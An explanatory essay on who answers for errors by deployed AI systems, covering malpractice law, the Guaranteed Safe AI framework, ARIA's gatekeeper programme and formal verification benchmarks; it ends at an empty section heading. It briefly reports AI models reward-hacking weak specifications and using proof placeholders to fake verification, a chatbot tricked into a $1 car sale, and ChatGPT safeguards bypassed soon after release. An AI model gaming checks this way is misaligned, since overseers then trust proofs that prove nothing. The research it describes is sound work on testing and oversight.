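# Guarantees and Accountability for AI Decisions: Who Answers When a Deployed System Errs

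## How professionals are made to answer for their decisions

Accountability for AI decisions concerns who must explain, pay for or be penalized for a mistake when an artificial intelligence system is used on real cases. A deployed reasoning system ("the system") is an AI system in real use that draws conclusions or makes decisions affecting people. Doctors, lawyers, officials and engineers once made many of these decisions. A court can order these professionals to pay for their mistakes, and a professional body can bar them from practice. Because a program has no money or career to lose, some people argue that nobody should deploy one without a guarantee, meaning a statement, made before use and backed by proof or data, of what the system will do or how often it will err. The human professions, which are the natural comparison, have mostly managed without guarantees.

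A case from London shows how unclear it can be who should answer for an error. A healthy man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. As Nolan (2025) reported in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, the invitation presumably came from an entry in his medical record that an AI tool called Annie had generated. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the entry left that out and listed chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and a set of drugs with their doses. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City. A doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS) called this a one-off human error, saying that a member of staff had noticed the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips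 are "fairly inevitable" when the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima Health, the company behind Annie, did not answer questions.

Three parties were involved in that record. Anima, which builds the AI product, is the developer. The general practice, which uses the system on its patients, is the deployer. The member of staff who worked with the summary is the user. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "provider" for the developer, and the term also covers a firm that has others build a system and sells it under its own name.

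In October 2026 the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, published a framework with separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*; Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Doctors have an interest in sharing responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* points out that uncertainty about the law on software can lead injured patients to pursue clinicians and hospitals instead of developers.

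### Harm, blame, compensation and punishment

"Who answers for it?" can mean four different things, and people often run them together.

Whether something caused harm is a factual question that can stay unresolved for years. Reuters found reports of at least 10 people injured in operations that used an AI-assisted navigation system for sinus surgery (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). The reports went to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose files may be incomplete and are not intended to establish causes. Acclarent, which faces a lawsuit over the device, replied that it had only distributed the device, according to MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety*.

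To blame someone is to judge that they behaved worse than they should have. A party can have a legal duty to compensate for a loss even if it did nothing wrong. Under vicarious liability, for example, a hospital may have to pay for the carelessness of a doctor it employs, even if it chose and supervised that doctor well. Punishment, whether a fine, a prison term or the loss of a licence, is aimed at the wrongdoer and need not give the victim anything. Under the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, which Tobey (2018) quotes in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, a surgeon whose patient died during an operation could lose his hands, regardless of how carefully he had operated. In the London case, the software and the member of staff both contributed to the error, and one could blame either. The patient could claim for little beyond an evening of worry.

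Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Someone is liable for negligence only if they caused harm by falling below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law expects of someone in their role. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of negligence. American lawyers long associated it with dangerous activities, and in 1938 the first *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, classed flying as one. Choi (2024) gives three reasons in *AI Malpractice*: pilots could not yet control aeroplanes as reliably as drivers controlled cars, an aeroplane out of control could do serious harm, and flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel.

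### The parts of professional accountability

A doctor's accountability starts with a licence to practise. Licensing sets a minimum of competence, and the authorities can revoke the licence. Practising without one is unlawful, and a lawsuit about AI has already raised that rule. In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he argues that the chatbot's conduct amounted to unlicensed medical practice. OpenAI says that it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals.

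At work, a doctor has to meet the standard of care. In most occupations, a jury decides what a reasonable person would have done, and it may find that an entire trade has been careless. For doctors and lawyers, Choi explains, US courts have traditionally let the jury consider only whether the professional departed from the customary practice of the field, and the jury may not condemn the custom itself. A minority school of thought within the profession can count as acceptable practice. A profession's customs may demand more or less than a jury would, so Choi argues that the professional standard is neither higher nor lower than the ordinary one, although people often assume it is higher. Some legal scholars think that courts have been moving back towards the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

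Professionals must also keep records. Medical regulators treat keeping proper notes as part of acceptable practice. An outsider can use those notes to compare a decision with customary practice years later, when nobody remembers the patient.

A patient who believes that a doctor fell short can bring a malpractice claim, which is a negligence claim against a professional. The patient has to show that a departure from the standard of care caused an injury. Evidence of the standard normally has to come from expert witnesses, unless the matter is common knowledge. Courts in many US states will not hear the claim without a certificate of merit signed by a member of the profession. These rules favour the doctor, but one rule that Choi lists favours the patient because it prevents professionals from using a contract to escape malpractice claims.

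When a malpractice claim succeeds, an insurer usually pays the damages. British law and some American states require doctors to carry insurance, and hospitals elsewhere commonly insist on it. Insurance makes injured patients more likely to receive the money, but it also means that careless doctors seldom pay damages personally.

Disciplinary bodies work separately from the courts. A medical board or bar authority acts for the public, can bring a case even if no one was harmed, and may reprimand, suspend or strike off a practitioner. Judges can also sanction lawyers directly, as some have done over court filings written by AI.

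### Due care instead of a correct result

A doctor or lawyer normally promises due care, not a correct result, so the patient or client bears the loss from a careful mistake. A doctor who follows accepted practice and still misses a rare cancer owes the patient nothing, even though the patient is as badly off as if the doctor had been careless. The usual justification is that medicine and law are inexact, so some patients die and some clients lose even with the best care. Choi calls such outcomes "statistical inevitabilities" and says jurors too easily find fault in them.

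A professional can also guarantee a result. In *Hawkins v. McGee* (New Hampshire, 1929), a surgeon had guaranteed that a skin graft would give a young man a perfect hand, but it left the hand worse. The court treated the guarantee as a warranty, a contractual promise about performance, and based the damages on the difference between the promised hand and the actual one. How carefully the surgeon had operated did not matter. Few doctors make such guarantees now, and Michigan, for one, enforces a promise of a cure only if it is in writing.

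Engineers routinely come closer to promising results. A licensed engineer who seals a design takes personal responsibility for it, and often certifies that it meets a building code or will carry a stated load. The engineer's ordinary duty is still reasonable care, so the failure of a sealed design is not always a breach. But Choi notes that courts have stopped deferring to custom in engineering and will second-guess the experts on a design. A contract can impose a stricter duty. In *Greaves v Baynham Meikle* (1975), the English Court of Appeal held structural engineers to a promise that a warehouse floor would be fit for loaded trucks, because both sides had understood that the floor was for that use. Lord Denning contrasted the engineers with the surgeon, who does not promise a cure. An engineer can calculate what a floor will bear and add a margin, while a physician facing an unusual set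 of symptoms has no such calculation to certify.

### How often professionals actually answer

The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined the records of patients in New York hospitals in 1984. *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (1991) reports disabling injuries caused by treatment in 1,133 of 30,195 records, or 3.7 per cent, and attributes the injuries of 280 patients to negligence. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records with malpractice claims across the state and found that eight of the 280 had filed claims. After weighting the sample to represent the state, they put the rate at 1.53 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 0 to 3.2 per cent).

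Statewide, the same researchers estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries per claim. That ratio understates how often negligent injuries go unclaimed, because most of the claims they examined did not concern a negligent injury. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* reports that reviewers found no injury in 26 of 51 claims and evidence of malpractice in nine. The Doctors Company sells malpractice insurance and has reason to stress weak claims, but its count is consistent with what Localio and colleagues published.

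*Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* argues that claims do not fall at random. It compares them to a screening test for a rare disease, where most positive results are false even if the test is informative. By rough arithmetic from the New York figures, about 100 of every 10,000 hospital patients suffered a negligent injury, and one or two of them claimed. The other 9,900 patients made 11 or 12 claims. Most claims were therefore misdirected, yet a negligently injured patient was about 13 times as likely to claim as anyone else. The paper, which draws on two large studies, puts the average at more than 20 times. Even so, claims are a very faint signal of negligence at any one hospital. On the New York figures, a hospital that halved its negligent injuries would see its claims fall by only about 6 per cent.

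Once a patient has filed a claim, the malpractice system is better at separating injuries caused by mistakes from other injuries. *Study: Four Out of 10 Medical Malpractice Cases are Groundless* (Claims Journal, 2006) reports on a Harvard review of 1,452 claims from five insurers, all closed between 1984 and 2004. Only 3 per cent involved no injury. Of the claims with an injury, 37 per cent lacked evidence of a medical mistake, and 72 per cent of those ended without a payment. Insurers' files don't cover people who never claimed, and on the 1984 figures those are nearly all of the negligently injured.

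Doctors very rarely lose their licences. American state boards revoke a few hundred a year, out of about a million licensed physicians, and many of those cases concern drugs, sexual misconduct or crime rather than misdiagnosis. If accountability keeps doctors careful, it is hardly because any particular error is likely to be penalised. Training or an exaggerated fear of lawsuits may have more influence.

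### Why programmers stand outside the system

Almost none of these mechanisms apply to people who write software. American plaintiffs have tried to sue programmers for malpractice since the early days of commercial software, but courts have almost always rejected the claims. The main exception is *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), in which a federal appeals court upheld a verdict that held computer consultants to a professional standard. Tobey reads the decision as recognising computer malpractice, while Choi (2020), in *Software as a Profession*, reads it more narrowly, as a court letting a harmless error stand.

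Judges have mostly decided whether an occupation is a profession by checking it against a list of traits, and difficult work alone has never been enough. In 1992 a federal court in New Jersey, hearing a dispute over a failed hospital billing system, described a profession as an occupation with long formal training, a licence, a code of ethics stricter than the market's, a system of discipline and a duty to put social responsibility before money. It found that programmers did not fit this description. A Minnesota court gave similar reasons in 2014, citing the lack of state licensing and substantial self-regulation.

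Attempts to license software engineers have gone badly. The US council that sets engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013. As Choi records, 81 candidates took it over five sittings, and the council announced it would drop the exam after April 2019.

Choi thinks courts use the wrong test to decide which occupations malpractice law covers. Medicine and law had little prestige and much infighting when judges first developed malpractice law, so high standing cannot have been a requirement. In Choi's view, the test should be the nature of the work, including whether its science is uncertain, whether bad outcomes are unavoidable, and whether society needs the service anyway. Ordinary programming would meet this test, though Choi is less sure about building AI. For now, a person harmed by software has to rely on ordinary negligence, product law or the contract. Courts have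 never settled what counts as reasonable care in writing code, and the seller usually wrote the contract. The programmers who built Annie also did not need a licence, so they did not have one at stake as a doctor at the London practice did.

### An example with numbers

In an invented example, a hospital buys a system from a developer to sort incoming referrals into urgent and routine, and its staff book appointments accordingly. The system handles 100,000 referrals a year. For every 1,000 referrals, it misses one urgent case, which then waits in the routine queue, so it misses 100 urgent cases a year. The average loss from a miss is $50,000, which adds up to $5 million a year, or $50 per referral. The error rate is a share of all referrals, many of which are routine, so the system misses more than one in 1,000 urgent cases.

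If those 100 patients filed claims at the rate Localio and colleagues found, one or two would do so each year, and the rest would bear close to $4.9 million of the loss. Even this estimate assumes that every miss resulted from negligence. A hospital that chose the system carefully and knowingly accepted its error rate would dispute negligence in every case.

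## The argument that a machine needs a guarantee

The hospital in that example might have to pay for a few of its system's mistakes, but the system itself would lose nothing. People who want a guarantee before anyone deploys such a system reason roughly as follows:

1. People rely on experts whose work they cannot check partly because they can make those experts answer for mistakes.
2. A system has no licence, money or liberty to lose.
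3. A system can repeat the same error for all its users at once, and the error may be hard to see.
4. So something has to stand in for the threat of consequences, and that should be a proof that the system is correct or a limit on how often it errs.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion that a machine needs a guarantee. Penalties for the company behind the system, or a long record of good results, might serve the same purpose.

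Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, makes a similar case by comparison with criminal law. Courts presume people innocent because jailing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Meijer, who designs programming languages, would reverse the presumption for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. An unsafe action can do serious harm, while blocking a safe one does almost none because the agent can write a new plan. In one example, a customer talked a car dealer's chatbot into selling a car for $1. Under Meijer's scheme, the agent would first write out the deal in a formal language, and a separate program would search it for any sale below the dealer's minimum price. The deal would go through only if the search found none.

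Blocking an action until someone has proved it correct works well for decisions that can wait. Suppose an action has probability p of causing harm H, and otherwise brings benefit B. Blocking it is better on average only if pH exceeds (1 − p)B. A dealer who makes a chatbot try again gives up almost no benefit, so even a tiny p justifies blocking. But a patient with an undiagnosed clot in the lung could lose a great deal if the system withheld its answer until someone had proved it correct.

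### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the technical proposal behind the argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They reason as safety engineers, and their case does not depend on what a machine has to lose. Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must pass demanding safety certification, and the researchers think AI systems that are at least as dangerous should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk, developers would have to show that a system is safe before using it.

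For Dalrymple and colleagues, a guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification, taking the world model as given, and produces a guarantee that outsiders can inspect. The guarantee may be a formal proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with standardised tests at level 2, and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong.

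The world model is needed because harm happens outside the program. Without it, a verifier could establish that the hospital's system marks every referral mentioning chest pain as urgent, but not how many patients come to harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can support a modest guarantee. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, they would conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But conditions may change, since other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Tests can also miss weaknesses that users soon find. Testers evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release.

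A proof has a comparable weakness, since it holds only relative to the world model. In a simple case that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A behaviour proved safe over n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in 10,000 and n at 1,000, that minimum is about 90 per cent, even if the proof contains no mistake.

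Medicine, one of the examples Dalrymple and colleagues give, shows how much work remains. The world model would cover the human body and the environmental factors in disease. The specification would be to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. That describes a good doctor reasonably well, but a program could not check it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as a system's task becomes more open-ended. They expect earlier results on narrow tasks, such as building a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

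Even a checkable specification may be the wrong one. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification concerns whether a system meets its specification, while validation concerns whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. A proof that the hospital's system follows its rules for sorting referrals would be verification, but doctors and patients would still have to judge whether those rules meet their needs.

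### ARIA's programme

Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to make the idea work through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme has a budget of about £60 million, according to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. ARIA originally wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The first plan, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI system operate only within agreed limits, based on a proof that a simple program could check. In Dalrymple's example of such a limit, the probability that the system harms anyone who would have been safe if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000.

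That limit is much stricter than it looks, because it covers everyone the system affects. Over a year at the hospital, with 100,000 referrals and independent errors, it would allow a harmful error in about one referral in a billion. The hospital's system misses an urgent case in one referral in 1,000. Whoever writes the specification also decides which patients count as harmed, by choosing what to compare the system with. The comparison here is with doing nothing, and an urgent patient might have waited just as long if nobody had sorted the referrals, in which case the system's miss would not count as harm. It might well count if the comparison were with a nurse sorting the referrals by hand.

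ARIA changed course in less than two years. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so paying teams to develop specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. Ammann (2026), who now directs the programme, published a new plan on 20 May 2026. It cancels the machine-learning part and moves £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

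The first applications in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* are in cybersecurity, where formal verification (mathematical proof that a program or answer meets its specification) already has some successes. In an American military research programme, verified components such as the operating-system core seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. *Safeguarded AI* mentions medical triage only in a long list of possible uses. The Safeguarded AI programme ends in late 2027, and a hospital that required a proof before letting a machine sort referrals would probably have to wait longer.

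Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Even if a system were proved to meet its specification, the people who approved that definition of correct behaviour could therefore answer for it.

### Experts who promise nothing

People trust doctors, who promise no particular result and are seldom penalized for their mistakes. The threat of penalties may therefore explain little of that trust, and a machine's immunity to penalties may matter less than the argument implies.

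A defender can reply that doctors have other reasons to be careful, including years of supervised training and a wish not to hurt anyone, and that nobody can assume these in a machine. Defenders can also point to engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good reason to want calculation wherever possible, but a weaker reason to forbid anything without it, since people kept using bridges while the theory improved.

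A system has nothing to lose, but a court can make its developer and deployer pay, which gives them a reason to reduce errors whatever the software is like. The defenders' best answer is that the hospital, facing only one or two claims a year, would have little financial reason to spend more than $100,000 a year on prevention. This is true only if patients rarely claim. A hospital that had to pay the full $5 million would have a strong reason to fix the system or stop using it, even without a guarantee. The need for a guarantee therefore depends partly on how well liability works.

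### Errors that repeat

A more distinctive problem is that a single system can repeat the same error wherever it is used. Suppose 1,000 clinics each see one patient with the same rare pattern of symptoms. If each doctor has a one in ten chance of missing it, independently of the others, about 100 patients will go undiagnosed, and the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that all the clinics rely on one system, and there is a one in ten chance that its training left it unable to recognise the pattern. The average is still 100, but the system will miss either none of the patients or all 1,000.

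A second opinion also stops helping when it comes from the same system. A second doctor would catch nine in ten of the first doctor's misses, but a second run of the same system would catch none, because two copies of one system do not fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule that if two safeguards each fail at most once in n cases, and fail independently, they fail together at most once in n² cases.

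If somebody compares the system's answers with what later happened to the patients, repeated errors are easier to find than scattered ones, and the developer can correct every copy at once. Without that comparison, an urgent case in the routine queue looks like any other routine case, perhaps for months. In London, the false diabetes entry led to an invitation that the patient could recognise as a mistake. If the software had left out a real illness instead, he might have received nothing. Monitoring after release can catch some of these errors, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it alongside proofs, with a backup system ready to take over. But an error will already have affected the first patients by the time anyone notices it.

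### Systems that err less than people

The most serious objection is that more people could die while we wait for a guarantee if the system is already better than the humans it would replace. In medicine, for example, Singh, Meyer and Thomas estimated in 2014 that about one in 20 American adults in outpatient care experiences a diagnostic error each year. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that American doctors miss about 1.5 per cent of heart attacks but 17.5 per cent of strokes.

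In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works like a panel of AI doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. The system and human physicians worked through simulated cases in which they had to ask for information step by step. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that there were 304 very hard cases and that physicians without references scored 22 per cent.

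If those results carried over to real emergency departments, a hospital that kept the system out until someone had proved it correct would give 33 more patients in every 100 a wrong diagnosis. It is uncertain whether they would. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. 박 repeats an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals usually give such hard cases to specialists or teams. Medical journals also tend to publish cases of serious or unusual illness, so scores on them give little indication of how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with an illness. A study with real patients at a Boston hospital should help. 박 reports that it has begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned.

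Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that "it errs less than doctors" is itself a claim about an error rate. Anyone who makes it needs evidence that holds for the patients on whom the hospital will use the system, and that evidence would amount to a statistical guarantee. The objection still succeeds against those who insist on proof. It also changes the standard from near perfection to outperforming the available doctors.

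A better average can still leave some people worse off. In the emergency cases, the system misdiagnosed 20 patients in 100, while the physicians correctly diagnosed 47. These totals do not show how many of the 20 a physician would have diagnosed correctly. The number could be anywhere from none to all, and those patients would have reason to complain even if the hospital had made the right choice overall.

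### Injured patients and certificates

A guarantee does not compensate those patients. The developer of the referral system could keep a promise of at most one miss per 1,000 referrals, and 100 patients a year would still bear their own losses. Defenders answer that a guarantee is meant to prevent harm. If a stricter guarantee halved the misses, it would save patients $2.5 million a year whether or not anyone sued, but the remaining 50 patients would still need compensation from another source.

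They could even be worse off if the developer used the certificate as a defence, arguing that it took reasonable care because its product stayed within the certified error rate. Official approval can be a strong defence under US medical device law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a balloon catheter barred an injured patient's state-law claims about its design. Patients can still sue over an approved device if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements.

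Dalrymple and colleagues would reply that their kind of guarantee is easier to challenge than a company's private tests, because the developer has to state the specification and every assumption. Regulators and the public can then object to what is stated, and ideally a public process would decide how much risk is acceptable. Ammann adds that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system actually in use. This openness would help people contest a bad certificate before deployment. Courts and legislatures would still have to decide how the certificate affects an injured person's claim afterwards. They could treat it as evidence of care without making it a complete defence.

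### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People who ask for a guarantee may want a system that is never wrong, a system with a known error rate, or someone to pay when the system is wrong.

Only a proof can support a promise that a system is never wrong, and a proof requires an exact definition of a wrong answer. Meijer's car dealer has such a definition, because a price is either below the minimum or it isn't. The hospital doesn't, because doctors can disagree about which referrals are urgent.

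Establishing an error rate requires less than giving a guarantee. The hospital could have doctors review a sample of referrals and estimate how many urgent cases the system misses, accepting that the reviewers will sometimes disagree. It could then compare the system with its own staff and plan for about 100 missed cases a year, though it would not know in advance which patients they would be.

A promise to pay requires neither a proof nor a low error rate. The developer could add $50 to the price of each referral and use the $5 million to compensate everyone the system failed. An injured patient would then get what a successful malpractice claim provides, without having to show that anyone was careless. But a developer that did not know the system's error rate could not set the price, and if it guessed too low, it might run out of money before paying everyone.

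## What a formal proof can promise

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries, while a proof can cover every input a program could ever receive. Engineers obtain such proofs by formal verification. A toy program that returns the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, is enough to show the steps:

1. Someone writes the specification in a formal language. Here the result must be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them.
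2. Someone writes the program: if a is at least b, return a, and otherwise return b.
3. Someone writes a proof that the program always meets the specification. If a is at least b, the program returns a, which meets all three conditions. If not, b is larger, and the program returns b, which meets them too.
4. A separate program, the checker, confirms that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

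An AI can write a program and its proof without anyone having to trust the AI, because the checker examines the finished proof regardless of where it came from. People do have to trust the checker, so its designers keep it small. Lean, a language for programs and proofs that many AI developers use, checks every proof with a core of a few thousand lines. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that people can audit a core of that size completely and cross-check it against independently written versions. Dafny and Verus, two other verification languages, automate more of the process by having a solver look for the proof after the programmer writes conditions next to the code, but users then have to trust the solver, which is much more complicated than Lean's core.

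Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that published proofs are often three to ten times as long as the code, and that large projects have often taken experts years. Verified software is therefore mostly found in operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography, where bugs are expensive enough to justify the work.

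### What people have proved

Formal proof has gone furthest in mathematics, because a mathematician needs a guarantee for only one answer at a time. The AI that finds a proof can be wrong nine times in ten, as long as the checker accepts the tenth attempt. De Moura reports that one mathematician working with an AI agent wrote a full 25,000-line Lean proof of the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks, while an earlier version had taken dozens of people more than a year. AI systems using Lean have also solved problems that had been open for decades. It also helps that mathematicians mostly agree on what their terms mean. Even so, Tan notes that a team of experts once needed a month just to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean.

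A proof about a program has to cover everything the program might do later. In an experiment that de Moura describes, Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original, at every compression level, for any file under a gigabyte. That is a strong guarantee against data loss, but it doesn't show that the program compresses well, because a program that stored every file without making it smaller could meet the same guarantee.

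Companies can also check individual decisions against written rules, as in Meijer's example of the car dealer. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which turns an organisation's policy document into logical rules and compares a chatbot's answers with them. Both the policy and the answers start out as ordinary sentences that the software must translate, and if it mistranslates a rule, its verdict can be logically valid and still wrong. Writing the rules in a formal language from the start avoids this problem. Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may use which files and services, and Tan reports that Amazon verified it in Lean. However, customers run a separate program written in another language, and Amazon relies on tests rather than a proof to check that it matches the Lean version.

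Proving something about a neural network itself is much harder. Researchers usually try to prove robustness, meaning that no small change to the pixels of a given photograph will change the network's label for it. They can do this for networks of limited size, but a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, and the networks that read such images can have tens of millions of adjustable values. Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a network can label a pedestrian as a shadow and keep that label under every small change to the pixels. To prove that it recognises pedestrians, someone would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody has such a definition. In most current work, researchers therefore check the network's outputs instead of proving anything about the network itself.

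### How often AI can write proved code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. They contrast it with "vibe coding", where an AI writes code from an informal request without a proof. In September 2025 they released 12,504 specifications and tested nine AI models on those that passed their quality checks. Each model usually had five attempts per task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. They also had to screen for cheating, because Lean lets the placeholder "sorry" stand in for a missing proof, and Dafny lets a program assume something false, from which anything can be proved.

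| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

People usually quote the figures in the middle column, which are higher than any single model achieved. Lean came last, probably because the models had learned it mainly from mathematics, not from proofs about code. The programs were short, typically under 100 lines.

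The Lean figure was out of date within months. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) retested 423 of the Lean tasks, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved 22.5 per cent in 2025. A newer model, GPT-5.4, solved only 24.6 per cent under a similar procedure with its reasoning switched off. When Yao let it reason before answering, keep its earlier attempts in view and search Lean's library of known results, it solved 60.3 per cent within ten calls to the model and 95.0 per cent within fifty. On arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography depends on, its success rate rose from 19 per cent at ten calls to 87 per cent at fifty. Much of the earlier shortfall was therefore due to the limited time and tools the models had. The ten-call run cost about $65, or 15 cents a task.

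Models still have room to improve on harder tests, though it is hard to say how much. *AlgoVeri* (2026) covers 77 classical algorithms with matching specifications in all three languages, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent of them in Dafny. But Gemini 3 Flash is a cheap model, and its score may be a poor guide to how stronger ones would do. In Yao's fifty-call test it managed only 38.1 per cent, while GPT-5.4 reached 95 per cent. Size is probably the more serious obstacle. Tan built a test from a real effort to verify a cryptography library that the messaging service Signal uses, and in May 2026 described the first results as weak. A hospital's booking software is far larger than a 100-line exercise, and no benchmark contains a specification for it.

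### The specification problem

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts its waiting list by urgency, and the specification requires only that no patient appear ahead of a more urgent one. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no patients in the wrong order. A proof that the program meets the specification would therefore be valid, and any proof checker would accept it.

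The hospital could also require the output to be as long as the input, but a program could meet that requirement by returning the same patient over and over. The usual fix is to require exactly the same patients, each appearing as many times as before. A program that meets this requirement does sort the list, but it can still shuffle patients who are equally urgent, so someone who has waited six months might end up behind someone who joined yesterday. Whether that is an error depends on what the hospital wants, but the checker can only test the program against the requirements the hospital wrote down.

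AI models readily find gaps in specifications when they are rewarded for it. Tan trained models to write Dafny programs by rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted the result, and the verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. But the models had been exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their work in response to the verifier, and the success rate on the cleaned set rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

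Careful people also write specifications with gaps. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their benchmark's successes by hand and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. De Moura mentions a published verification of Rabia, a method by which networked computers reach agreement, that contained an inconsistency no one had noticed across two separate tools. Having an AI write the specification does not obviously help. Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *VERINA* that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, wrote specifications that were both sound and complete for 52.3 per cent of tasks.

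In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often "verified" programs had been checked for correct answers. They rebuilt an earlier method in which an AI writes a program in Dafny, has the verifier check it and then translates it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they ran the method ten times on each of the 164 short exercises in a standard set called HumanEval. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1 per cent. Only 5.3 per cent of the accepted programs contained a postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result, and only 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a definition in the specification. For most of the programs, Dafny had checked properties such as whether they would finish running, but not whether they gave the right answer. On two larger sets of exercises, the shares of programs with a postcondition that referred to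 the specification were 2.7 and 2.3 per cent.

The 1.9 per cent makes the result look worse than it is, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition. The 5.3 per cent is more serious, but it may reflect the prompt more than the model, since Vempaty and colleagues copied the prompt from the earlier work and its worked example has no postcondition. Most of the programs were also right, with 92.6 per cent of all attempts passing HumanEval's ordinary tests. A buyer would have had good reason to trust the code, but only because of the tests.

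Vempaty and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on certificates. It used their own system, which rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. On a set of Rust exercises, the system produced 1,080 fully verified programs, of which 124 (11.5 per cent) failed tests it had not seen. On a set of contest problems, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8 per cent). Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust. The other likely cause is a weak specification. In the researchers' example, the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer be zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

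One remedy is to try the specification on answers known to be wrong and see whether it rules them out. The researchers applied a set of checks, including this one, to the 1,316 contest programs that were both verified and passing their tests, and only 535 passed them all. A specification can evidently be too loose even when the program works. This would matter once someone rewrote the program and relied on the old specification to catch mistakes.

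A court or regulator looking at a "verified" product would therefore need to see the specification and have someone who knows the work challenge it. De Moura points out that a specification for a medical device contains value judgements as well as logic.

### Writing fault into the mathematics

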